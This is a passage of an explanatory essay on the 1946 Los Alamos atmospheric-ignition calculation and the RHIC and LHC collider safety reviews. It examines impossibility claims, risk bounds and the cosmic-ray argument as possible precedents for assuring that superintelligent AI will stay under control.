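# Atmospheric ignition and collider safety reviews as precedents for ruling out an AI catastrophe

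## The two cases and the ideas they need

Physicists have twice had to seriously consider whether an experiment they were preparing could destroy the world. The first time was during the Second World War, when some of the people building the atomic bomb wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the Earth's atmosphere. The second ran from 1999 to 2008 and concerned particle colliders, which smash atomic nuclei or smaller particles together. The question came up first for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York, and then for a larger one at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Both times the physicists answered that no such disaster would happen, and the experiment went ahead.

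The outside scientists who advise CERN's governing body accepted, in CERN's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, that it is legitimate to ask about danger when a new accelerator reaches higher energies than its predecessors. But a rule against any experiment for which someone can describe a way to end human life would stop a great deal of work, because such descriptions are easy to come up with. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the proposed mechanisms generally depend on speculative effects that nobody has observed, though established physics does not obviously rule them out. Nobody can safely test such a mechanism by trying it, so the decision has to rest on arguments made in advance, and people disagree about how good those arguments must be.

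People now cite the two cases in discussions of artificial intelligence because some researchers fear that humans could lose control of a superintelligent system and want to know whether its builders could give a comparable assurance beforehand. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the probability of such a loss of control the Compton constant, after a physicist on the bomb project.

### The bomb, 1942 to 1946

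An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium or plutonium. Fusion, which powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light nuclei. In 1941, before the first atomic bomb was built, Enrico Fermi suggested that a fission explosion could ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Edward Teller pursued the idea for a decade. In July 1942 he discussed fusion further with Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski, Robert Serber and a few others at Berkeley, California.

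If a bomb could ignite deuterium, it might also ignite the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller's calculations suggested the heat of a fission explosion could trigger runaway fusion in the air, and that he took them to Bethe and other colleagues. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico where the bomb was designed, had considered the possibility by 1942. Several physicists then did the calculations and concluded that ignition could not happen, according to a 1991 interview with Bethe that Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* draws on.

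The first test of a nuclear bomb, code-named Trinity, took place near Alamogordo, New Mexico, on 16 July 1945. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August used the same explosive system, which *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021) describes in detail. Later writers cite Los Alamos report LA-602, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (hereafter the 1946 report), as the proof of safety. Its central claim is that heated air would radiate energy away faster than nuclear reactions could replace it. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed the report in August 1946, more than a year after the test, so it cannot have been what reassured the people at Trinity.

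Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they normally fuse only if they collide very fast, which in practice requires an enormous temperature. A reaction is self-sustaining when it keeps producing the conditions it needs to continue. In a fission bomb, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. A fusion reaction spreading through air would behave more like a fire, with nitrogen nuclei as the main fuel. To keep going, it would have to heat fresh air at least as fast as energy leaked away.

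Nuclear physicists often state temperature as an energy, because temperature reflects how energetically the particles of a substance are moving. The conversion is

$$E = k_B T,$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. One electronvolt (eV), the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, corresponds to about 11,600 degrees. A million electronvolts (MeV) corresponds to nearly 12 billion degrees. The centre of the Sun, at some 15 million degrees, comes to only about 1,300 eV, so a temperature of several MeV is extreme even by the standards of stars.

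The remaining term is the cross section $\sigma$, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another for a particular reaction. Physicists measure it in barns. One barn is $10^{-24}$ square centimetres, roughly the area of a large nucleus seen face on. A nucleus moving at speed $v$ through material with $n$ target nuclei per unit volume reacts at a rate of $n\sigma v$. The cross section changes with the energy of the collision, and where nobody has measured it, anyone calculating the rate has to infer a value from theory or assume a pessimistic one.

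### The colliders, 1999 to 2008

Questions of this sort had come up repeatedly as laboratories built new accelerators. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a collision could destabilise empty space. In 1999 the question reached the newspapers. Eric Johnson, a law professor who thought courts might one day face similar cases over nanotechnology or intelligent machines, traces the story in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) to a letter in the July 1999 issue of *Scientific American*. A reader, Walter Wagner, asked whether Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), then about to start, might create black holes. Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics, replied that this was not credible. He added, apparently as an afterthought, that the machine might conceivably make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of an unfamiliar kind of matter. His reply brought the word to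 public attention, although he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible".

On 18 July the *Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". The next day Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, announced that responsible scientists had examined the issues and found "no chance that any phenomenon produced by RHIC will lead to disaster", as reported in Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999). He also convened a committee of four physicists, including Wilczek, to set out the arguments in one place. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), is dated 28 September, ten weeks after Marburger had announced the conclusion. In it they judged the proposed mechanisms "firmly excluded" by evidence, by theory or by both. Brookhaven National Laboratory celebrated the collider's commissioning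 on 4 October and publicised the report two days later in its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999). Meanwhile, three theorists at CERN, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), also found the machine safe, with a different argument, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* RHIC started up in 2000.

CERN's management in turn commissioned a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring 27 kilometres around, from a panel of independent experts, the LHC Safety Study Group. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), here called the 2003 report, found "no basis for any conceivable threat", as quoted by Physics World. When the machine was nearly finished, CERN asked a second panel, the LHC Safety Assessment Group, to update the work.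 *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), here called the 2008 review, upheld the earlier conclusion and added to the arguments for it.

CERN's governing Council received the new review in June 2008, and a journal published it on 5 September, according to CERN (2008). Five days later operators steered the first beam around the ring, without any collisions (CERN, *First beam in the LHC*, 2008). A failure in a connection between magnets soon interrupted the start-up (CERN Courier, *LHC first beam*, 2008). By then Wagner, who wrote the 1999 letter, and Luis Sancho had sued in Hawaii to stop the machine.

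What a collider can make depends on its collision energy, the energy available when one views the collision from a frame in which the two particles' momenta cancel. The LHC's design called for protons of 7 TeV (7 trillion electronvolts) meeting head-on, which makes all 14 TeV available. A fast proton striking one at rest is much less efficient, because most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. For a proton of energy $E$ hitting a stationary proton of mass $m$,

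$$E_{\text{collision}} \approx \sqrt{2mc^2E},$$

so a hundredfold increase in $E$ buys only a tenfold increase in collision energy. Matching the LHC this way takes a proton of about $10^{17}$ eV, or 100,000 TeV.

Such protons occur in nature as cosmic rays, which are particles from outer space, mostly atomic nuclei. Physicists have measured their energies and arrival rates for decades, and the most energetic reach around $10^{20}$ eV, far above anything an accelerator can produce. Much of the collider debate depended on the cosmic-ray argument, the inference that collider collisions are safe because similar or more energetic ones have occurred in nature for billions of years without disaster.

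The energy of a single collision in a collider is tiny by everyday standards. Ellis and colleagues compare the energy of one LHC proton collision to that of two mosquitoes colliding. Busza and colleagues observed that if total energy were the right measure, hitting a fastball would be more dangerous than any accelerator experiment. The concern is about energy concentrated in a very small volume, so RHIC's totals can also mislead. Two gold nuclei collide there with a total of about 40 TeV, more than two LHC protons do, but each nucleus contains 197 protons and neutrons, and a single pair of these particles, one from each nucleus, collides with only about 0.2 TeV.

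Strangelets dominated the discussion of RHIC. The protons and neutrons in ordinary matter consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would contain roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks. Most theoretical work implies that any strangelet would fall apart within about a nanosecond. To be dangerous, it would have to last longer and have a negative charge, so that it attracted ordinary nuclei and could convert them into more of itself. Dar and colleagues describe this process as ending with the Earth reduced to a ball about a hundred metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would gather a cloud of electrons, as a nucleus does, and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in.

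Vacuum decay would be worse, because the destruction would spread well beyond the Earth. In modern physics, empty space may exist in different states, as water can be liquid or ice, and nobody knows for certain that its present state has the lowest possible energy. If it does not, a violent enough disturbance might create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

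Microscopic black holes became the main worry at the LHC. Under Einstein's theory of gravity the machine could not make them, because gravity between individual particles is far too weak. In a few of the speculative theories that give space extra dimensions, gravity becomes strong enough at very short distances. Even then, physicists expect tiny black holes to disappear almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking derived this process in the 1970s, but Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that no experiment had directly detected it by 2008. The fear was that a black hole would fail to disappear, settle inside the Earth and absorb it. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* gives short lay accounts of all these scenarios, and of a less prominent one involving particles with a single magnetic pole.

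### "Impossible", "below p" and "about p"

Let $P$ be the probability that an experiment causes the catastrophe. Someone defending the experiment can claim that $P$ is zero, that $P$ is no greater than some number $p$, or that $P$ is about $p$. People often confuse these claims, but they need different evidence and support different decisions.

Marburger's "no chance" is a claim of impossibility, as is the remark by CERN's director general, Robert Aymar, that any suggestion of risk from the LHC was "pure fiction". Bethe made the same claim about the bomb when he answered a 1975 letter that had revived the fear: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." All three meant that the event would contradict well-tested physics or plain observation, not that it was logically impossible, so their claims are only as strong as that physics or observation. It is also easy to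 move from calling an event unlikely to calling it impossible. In the abstract of their 1946 report, which Inside Science reproduces, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller first wrote that no chain reaction was "likely" to start, and a few lines later that a further effect would make one "impossible".

A claim that $P$ is at most $p$ is a risk bound, and the clearest example comes from the colliders. Dar and colleagues said outright that they were not estimating the risk. They used conservative assumptions, chosen to make the danger look larger than it probably was, and asked how often gold collisions could produce slow-moving strangelets without contradicting what astronomers see. Their answer was less than once in $10^{19}$ collisions. RHIC was to make about $2 \times 10^{10}$ collisions a year, so

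$$2 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{-19} = 2 \times 10^{-9}$$

such strangelets a year at most, or one in 500 million years. Hence their statement that RHIC could safely run for that long.

The same paper contains a much looser bound. Dar and colleagues wrote that one could deduce from the Moon's survival under cosmic rays only that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in five years was of the order of one in a thousand. Their preferred calculation puts it below about one in a hundred million for the same period, even if every slow strangelet were fatal. The two calculations differ only in the evidence they use, so a bound of one in a thousand may reflect poor evidence about a harmless machine rather than a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom.

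A risk estimate is a claim that $P$ is about $p$, a best judgement of the probability itself. The famous estimate for the atomic bomb is second-hand. In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, would have stopped the work if the chance of vaporising the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability.

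Whether a decision-maker needs a bound or an estimate of the risk depends on the decision. A bound of one in a billion is enough for someone willing to accept any risk below that level, even if they don't know how far below it the true risk is. Someone weighing the danger against the value of the physics needs an estimate, because using a conservative bound instead would exaggerate the danger, perhaps enormously. Even when the calculated risk is very small or zero, the person who derived it may have made a mistake. A one-in-a-million chance of error is negligible in ordinary research, but in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent called it "alarmingly high" when the planet is at stake.

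## The Los Alamos calculation on igniting the atmosphere

In their 1946 report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast heated air would gain energy from nuclear reactions with how fast it would lose energy. The ignition temperature would be the temperature at which the two rates are equal. If losses are greater at every temperature, there is no ignition temperature, and the heated air cools however hot the bomb made it. This part of the argument therefore doesn't depend on the bomb's design.

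### Energy gained from nitrogen

The Los Alamos physicists worried most about nitrogen, because oxygen and the rarer gases in air have more stable nuclei, which yield comparatively little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react in several ways. The most dangerous reaction produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 MeV. Merging into a single silicon nucleus would release more energy, but that happens rarely, and a gamma ray would carry the energy away instead of leaving it in the air.

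Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so Konopinski and his colleagues adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". They assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV, although other possible outcomes release less. They also assumed that the products gave up all their energy on the spot, and that this energy went first to other nuclei, where it could cause more reactions. They set the cross section at about 2 barns, roughly the full area that two nitrogen nuclei present to each other, as if every pair that touched reacted.

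Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, calls the 2-barn estimate of the cross section crude but most likely a reliable upper limit, and simple arithmetic supports him. A cross section of 2 barns means that nuclei react whenever their centres come within 8 femtometres (fm, $10^{-15}$ metres) of each other. Standard estimates of nuclear size put the centres of two touching nitrogen nuclei about 6 fm apart, which would make the cross section nearer 1 barn. Cross sections can be far larger than nuclei, as they are for slow neutrons, because a slow particle behaves like a wave much wider than its target. But nitrogen nuclei colliding at 10 MeV are too heavy and fast for that, and wave effects would increase the distance at which they react by only about half a femtometre.

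With these assumptions the energy gained per second by each nitrogen nucleus is

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\, n\,\langle\sigma v\rangle\, Q \approx 4.2\times10^{5}\,\sqrt{T}\ \text{MeV per second}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about $4\times10^{19}$. $Q$ is the 17.7 MeV released by each reaction, $T$ is the temperature in MeV, and the angle brackets denote an average over the speeds in a hot gas. The formula includes a factor of one half because each reaction involves two nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, it gives about 1.3 million MeV per second.

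The formula leaves out the electrical repulsion between nuclei. To bring two nitrogen nuclei, each with seven protons, to within 8 fm of each other takes

$$B \approx \frac{7 \times 7 \times 1.44}{8}\ \text{MeV} \approx 8.8\ \text{MeV},$$

where 1.44 is the repulsion energy, in MeV, of two protons 1 fm apart. Nuclei with less energy than this can still react by tunnelling, a quantum effect that occasionally lets a particle through a barrier it cannot climb. The Los Alamos group did the sum both ways. In one version the 2 barns applied at every energy, as if the repulsion did not exist. In the other they reduced the cross section below the barrier according to the probability of tunnelling. The second method came from astrophysics. George Gamow and Teller had used it in 1938 to work out how fast nuclei react in stars, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*.

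Hydrogen might also have added to the energy gain. It is scarce in ordinary air, but an explosion over the ocean could raise clouds of steam. The authors considered two energetic reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen. One needs nitrogen-15, which makes up less than half a percent of natural nitrogen. For the other, they expected a cross section of no more than about 1 barn, below what they had already assumed for nitrogen. They also considered whether the fragments of one reaction could react with fresh nitrogen. The measured cross sections for neutrons and alpha particles on nitrogen peaked at about an eighth of a barn.

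### Energy lost as radiation

Hot nuclei share energy quickly with other nuclei and slowly with electrons, because a nitrogen nucleus is about 25,000 times heavier than an electron and loses little energy in each collision with one. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays or gamma rays, known as bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). The electrons settle at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it, which is well below 1 MeV even when the nuclei are at 10 MeV. The authors assumed that all the energy went to the nuclei first, which kept the electrons as cool as they could plausibly be and the calculated radiation losses low.

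Air is highly transparent to radiation of this kind, so most of it escapes. Wiescher and Langanke describe the Trinity fireball as opaque, with its heat trapped inside, but trapping the radiation would not help the reaction, because radiation at such temperatures takes up an enormous amount of energy. The 1946 report makes this point without a worked example, but a rough estimate can illustrate it. If every nitrogen nucleus in a volume of air reacted and no radiation escaped, the energy released would fill that volume with radiation at only about 1,400 eV. That is roughly the temperature at the centre of the Sun, where nitrogen nuclei practically never react with one another, so air that kept its radiation would be far too cold to keep burning.

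The safety factor is the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain:

$$S(T) = \frac{L(T)}{G(T)}.$$

At the lower temperatures losses exceed gains by factors in the thousands, but the safety factor falls steeply as the air gets hotter, and the barrier explains most of this. In a gas at temperature $T$, the share of collisions energetic enough to clear a barrier $B$ is

$$\left(1+\frac{B}{T}\right)e^{-B/T}.$$

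With a barrier of 8.8 MeV, the share is about 0.15% at 1 MeV, 21% at 3 MeV and 78% at 10 MeV. Radiation losses increase much more slowly over the same range. According to the report's abstract, which Wiescher quotes, the safety factor falls to only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV, a "disquieting feature".

A factor of 1.6 is small for a question of this kind, and engineers often allow more for a bridge. The margin would disappear if the true cross section were above 3.2 barns, or if the true radiation losses were more than a third below the calculated ones. A cross section that large is very hard to believe, for the reasons already given. The calculated losses had some experimental support. Wiescher describes wartime work at the University of Notre Dame, where an electron accelerator operated secretly for the bomb project and was used to study how electrons and radiation lose energy in matter.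 The results were classified, but he concludes from later publications that they confirmed the losses Arthur Compton had estimated. So the theory of the losses was fairly secure, and the calculation used values close to the maximum for the gains, which nobody had measured.

A cruder check using the report's figures makes the safety factor's low point at 10 MeV look less alarming. Each reaction uses up two nitrogen nuclei, so burning yields at most about 9 MeV per nucleus. At a temperature of 10 MeV, a nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, not counting the energy of its electrons. Burned air therefore could not heat an equal amount of fresh air to 10 MeV, even with no losses. The bomb could supply the difference at first, but its contribution would be diluted as the reaction spread, and the temperature would drop to where the safety factor is larger.

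### How much air a bomb would have to heat

Even a reaction that gained more energy than it lost would need a large enough region to start in. About 15 of the 17.7 MeV goes to the alpha particle, and if that particle flies out into cold air, the reaction loses that energy. In ordinary air the particle would stop within a few tens of centimetres. In extremely hot air it goes much further, because the electrons are moving too fast to slow it effectively. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* puts that distance at 57 metres and takes it as the smallest radius that would keep a substantial part of the energy inside.

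A sphere of air that size contains about $4\times10^{31}$ nuclei and $3\times10^{32}$ electrons. Heating the nuclei alone to 10 MeV takes

$$4\times10^{31} \times \tfrac{3}{2} \times 10\ \text{MeV} = 6\times10^{32}\ \text{MeV}.$$

A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about $5\times10^{26}$ MeV if every nucleus splits, so heating the nuclei alone would take the energy from 1.2 million kilograms. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" puts the total at about 1.5 million kilograms with the electrons included, assuming that all the material fissions and all the energy goes into the air. It then allows that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air, which raises the figure to 150 million kilograms.

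The Trinity bomb yielded the equivalent of about 20,000 tons of TNT, from the fission of roughly one kilogram of material. Even without the 1% allowance, the sphere needs about 27,000 megatons, more than a million times Trinity's yield. That is also over 500 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton Tsar Bomba of 1961. Designers can misjudge a bomb's yield, as American designers did with the Castle Bravo test in 1954, but not by factors this large.

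The authors noted that a hydrogen bomb burning deuterium might be more dangerous than a fission bomb of the same energy, because deuterium nuclei carry too little charge to make electrons radiate efficiently. Less of the energy would turn into radiation inside the bomb, and more would be left to heat the air.

They also looked at a reaction that turns two nitrogen nuclei into oxygen and carbon. These products carry much more charge than an alpha particle and stop sooner, so the heated sphere could be as small as 7 metres in radius. That sphere holds about 540 times less air than the 57-metre one, and about 50 megatons, the yield of the Tsar Bomba, would heat it at perfect efficiency. Size alone is therefore not much of a safeguard for this reaction. The protection comes from the energy released, which is only about 10.5 MeV instead of 17.7. With the same losses and a smaller gain, the lowest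 safety factor rises from 1.6 to about 2.7.

No bomb comes close to perfect efficiency at heating air in this way. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the air around a nuclear explosion reaches only a few million degrees, whereas a temperature of 10 MeV is about 116 billion degrees. At the lower temperature, the nuclei have far too little energy to overcome their repulsion, so fusion is very unlikely.

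### Losses that grow as the fire spreads

The safety factor of 1.6 counts only bremsstrahlung that escapes without hitting anything. In a larger volume of hot air, a photon is likely to hit an electron on its way out. In this collision, called Compton scattering, the photon usually gains energy if the electron is very hot. The electrons lose that energy and replace it with energy from the nuclei.

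Given the number of electrons in air, light that is not too energetic travels about 40 metres through air of normal density before it scatters (the most energetic gamma rays go further). In a sphere a few metres across, nearly all of it escapes without scattering. Scattering is common once the sphere is large enough to retain its alpha particles, so a region large enough for the reaction also suffers the additional loss.

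A nuclear reaction in air would become harder to sustain as it grew, unlike an ordinary fire, which keeps its heat better as it gets larger. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" models the reaction as a burning shell expanding outward, and later as a flat front moving through the air. It concludes that Compton scattering would quench the reaction within a few hundred metres, whereas the atmosphere is many kilometres deep. Based on this further energy loss, the abstract states that a chain reaction in air is impossible, even with a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres.

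### A worst-case energy balance and its weak points

The report is an example of what one could call a worst-case energy balance under settled theory. Someone making such an argument identifies a quantity that the catastrophe cannot do without, here energy, and uses well-tested theory to work out how fast the process gains and loses it. Where a number is unknown, they put in the most dangerous value that the theory permits. If losses still exceed gains in every state the system could reach, the process cannot sustain itself. In symbols, they show that

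$$L_{\min}(T) > G_{\max}(T) \quad \text{for every } T,$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the least the losses could be and $G_{\max}$ the most the gains could be.

An argument like this can work even when an important quantity is unknown. Nobody at Los Alamos knew the cross section for nitrogen, but they knew that a larger one was worse and that geometry limited its size. Without both facts, they could not have deliberately overestimated the danger. The argument also requires a complete list of the important ways to gain energy, because pessimistic assumptions about the listed reactions cannot make up for a missing one.

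On the last page, Konopinski and his colleagues wrote that it was "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction could propagate, and that unlimited propagation was even less likely. This is weaker than the abstract's "impossible". They considered further work highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument" and the lack of satisfactory experimental foundations. They also admitted a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going in the atmosphere.

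The missing experiments were the least serious of these problems. The calculation used a nitrogen cross section near its upper limit, so a measurement was much more likely to increase the safety factor than to reduce it. The complexity of the argument was more serious, because pessimistic numbers don't protect against an algebra mistake or a process that nobody thought of. The possibility of a less simple mode of burning was also a real gap, because the calculation described air with a definite temperature and a reaction spreading as a smooth front, but did not show that every possible disturbance would behave like that.

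They also warned that even if the reaction died out within a few hundred metres, the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination of the atmosphere might be catastrophic worldwide. The energy balance rules out a fire that consumes the whole atmosphere, but it does not rule out this kind of damage from a more limited explosion.

### Later checks

Alexander Zucker and others made the measurements in the 1950s by firing nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen. They used a cyclotron at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a type of particle accelerator, which began operating in 1952. Wiescher and Langanke report that Zucker later said that, for security reasons, nobody had told the experimenters directly why the data were of interest.

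Accounts of what they found differ slightly. Wiescher writes that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimates of the fusion rate, and says the same in his slides for a lecture, *Historical developments and moments in Nuclear Astrophysics*. In his article with Langanke, the measured probability of fusion is smaller than the geometric cross section that Teller and his colleagues had assumed. The article's statement is more specific and so probably more reliable, but the two accounts are compatible if "confirmed" means that the estimate held up as an upper limit. A smaller cross section raises the safety factor proportionally, so if the true cross section were half the assumed one, the lowest safety factor would double to 3.2.

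The question came up again for the oceans, because water is some 800 times denser than air and full of hydrogen. Density hardly changes the safety factor, since energy gains and losses both rise in proportion to it. But alpha particles stop sooner in a denser material, so a bomb would have to heat a smaller region. The energy needed to heat the smallest workable sphere falls with the square of the density. For a material as dense as water, that is a reduction of more than half a million times, which would remove most of the protection that size gives in air. The oceans are still safe because the fusion of hydrogen with oxygen, the most abundant partner available, releases little energy and has an extremely small cross section, as Wiescher explains.

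Wiescher also told Advanced Science News, in *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?*, that the atmosphere is too thin for any bomb to ignite. He said that even an atmosphere as dense as that of Venus, about 100 times denser than Earth's, would be less dense than water, which underwater tests did not ignite. This is weaker evidence than the energy balance because water contains almost no nitrogen, so we can infer little from its failure to burn about how dense nitrogen would behave.

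The most thorough theoretical check was *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979), by Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. They asked what conditions an atmosphere or ocean would have to meet for a nuclear detonation to travel through it for an arbitrarily long distance, rather than following one reaction from one kind of bomb. They distinguished detonations in which the radiation is about as hot as the matter from those in which the matter is much hotter, which are essentially the cases of trapped and escaping radiation that the 1946 report had dealt with more briefly. They also evaluated what chains of fusion reactions, in which the products of one reaction set off others, could contribute. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a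 detonation under any circumstances.

Weaver and Wood also calculated how different the Earth would have to be for an ocean to burn. It could burn if one hydrogen atom in 300 were deuterium, 20 times the actual share of one in 6,000, and if something set it off with about 20 million megatons, the yield of 400,000 Tsar Bombas. This result is more reassuring than showing only that energy losses exceed gains, because it measures how far the real world is from a dangerous one. It also partly addresses the other modes of burning that the 1946 report had left open, although Weaver and Wood considered flat layers and did not try to cover every irregular disturbance.

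According to Wiescher and Langanke, the original analysis omitted a reaction in which neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. The report discusses only the neutrons that burning nitrogen would produce, and only as a possible source of more heat. The omission doesn't affect the conclusion, because the reaction releases well under 1 MeV. But by the 1960s, nuclear tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere through this reaction.

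## The argument from cosmic rays

The 1946 calculation depended on a complete list of the ways air could gain energy. Nobody could write such a list for a new collider, because physicists build colliders partly to find things they don't expect. The collider reviews therefore relied heavily on an argument that needs no list. It has four premises:

1. Cosmic rays have produced collisions at least as energetic as the collider's, and many more of them.
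2. Those collisions resemble the collider's in every way that matters.
3. If any of them had made something dangerous, the destruction would be visible.
4. Astronomers see no such destruction.

If all four claims are true, the collider is safe whatever its collisions produce, including things nobody has thought of. Ellis and colleagues pointed out in their 2008 review that, because they reasoned from observations, the same method could deal with hazards suggested later. Critics have mostly attacked the claims about resemblance and visibility.

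### Counting the collisions

Cosmic rays of at least $10^{17}$ eV, the energy needed to match an LHC collision, arrive at a rate of about $5\times10^{-14}$ per square centimetre per second, or one per square kilometre every half hour or so. The Earth's surface is about $5\times10^{18}$ square centimetres, and its age of 4.5 billion years is $1.4\times10^{17}$ seconds, so the total number of hits is

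$$5\times10^{-14} \times 5\times10^{18} \times 1.4\times10^{17} \approx 3.5\times10^{22}.$$

The LHC was expected to produce about $10^{17}$ proton collisions in each of its two largest detectors over its working life. Ellis and colleagues concluded that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. CERN's public summary gives the number as about a million, which these figures don't support.

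The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so its total is about a billion LHC programmes. The visible universe contains some $10^{22}$ stars, which brings the total to about $10^{31}$ programmes, and cosmic rays add another $3\times10^{13}$ every second.

About 250,000 cosmic rays with enough energy to produce collisions like the LHC's hit the Earth each second, while the LHC was designed to produce about two billion collisions a second in its two main detectors. The atmosphere therefore takes some 25,000 years to have as many of these collisions as one LHC programme. The slower rate doesn't matter if each collision is a separate event, because the danger then depends only on the number of collisions.

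The count also treats the cosmic rays as protons. In a heavier nucleus the protons and neutrons share the energy, so fewer of them reach the LHC's level. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged in a note that their estimate would have to be divided by the number of protons and neutrons in the nucleus. If every cosmic ray were an iron nucleus, which has 56, the Earth's total would fall from 100,000 programmes to about 2,000. The most energetic cosmic rays seem to be something between protons and heavier nuclei (Strumia 2023, *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*). Even 2,000 programmes would leave a comfortable margin for a hazard that a single collision could set off.

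### Vacuum decay

Hut and Rees applied the argument in 1983 to vacuum decay, the hazard it suits best. A vacuum bubble would expand at the same rate however fast the colliding particles were moving, and no material could stop it. The collision could have happened anywhere from which the bubble would have had time to reach us.

Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that future accelerators more powerful than the LHC might exceed the energy of any cosmic-ray collision in the Earth's atmosphere. He and Rees therefore considered rarer collisions between two very energetic cosmic rays in space. These rays can meet head-on, as in a collider, so the collision energies reach about $10^{20}$ eV, some seven million times the LHC's. Hut and Rees found that plenty of these collisions had already happened within our past light cone, the region of space and time from which a signal travelling at the speed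 of light could have reached us by now.

Two heavy nuclei create high energy densities over a larger volume than two protons do, which might conceivably make a difference. Hut extended the analysis to heavy nuclei in 1984, and Busza and colleagues updated it for RHIC. They estimated that about $10^{47}$ collisions between iron nuclei had occurred in our past light cone at RHIC's energy or above, compared with $2\times10^{11}$ planned for the machine. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are $10^{10}$ times rarer, which leaves about $10^{37}$. Nobody had measured the abundance of such heavy nuclei at these energies, so Busza and colleagues extrapolated from lower ones. The extrapolation could be wrong by many orders of magnitude without changing the conclusion.

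Physicists don't know whether the vacuum can decay. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and their non-gravitational forces, the answer depends on the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. Above a field strength of about $10^{10}$ GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts), the energy of empty space may drop below its present value. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the vacuum is completely stable if the top-quark mass is below a limit of about 171.5 ± 0.4 GeV. The average measured mass is within about one standard deviation of that limit, so the question is open. If the vacuum is unstable, its expected lifetime is still much longer than the age of the universe. Undiscovered particles could change the answer either way.

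Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 20 physicists how likely it is that the vacuum can decay. Their answers ranged from almost zero to 95%, with an average of 46%. The physicists also estimated the probability that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay if it is possible. Eleven answered 0%, and four of those reasoned that otherwise it would have happened already. Five gave 90% or more, arguing that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow.

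Strumia calculated that triggering decay of the Higgs vacuum requires about 1,000 Higgs bosons, the particles associated with the Higgs field, overlapping in a tiny region. Their total energy could be as little as 500 joules, roughly that of a pistol bullet. But a collision between two particles, however energetic, almost never produces so many at once. The probability is suppressed by a factor of about $e^{-1000}$, while the number of cosmic-ray collisions near the relevant energy is below $e^{160}$ even on the most optimistic assumptions.

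Strumia confirms that two-particle collisions are safe, but for a slightly different reason than the cosmic-ray argument gives. The universe survived because its collisions were of a kind that can hardly ever trigger this decay. A thousand cosmic rays have never collided at one point at such energies, so their record provides no evidence about a machine that could focus a thousand Higgs bosons together, though Strumia considers such a machine wildly unrealistic. Comparing energies alone would not reveal that the number of particles matters. That requires a theory of how the decay starts.

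### What survivors can infer

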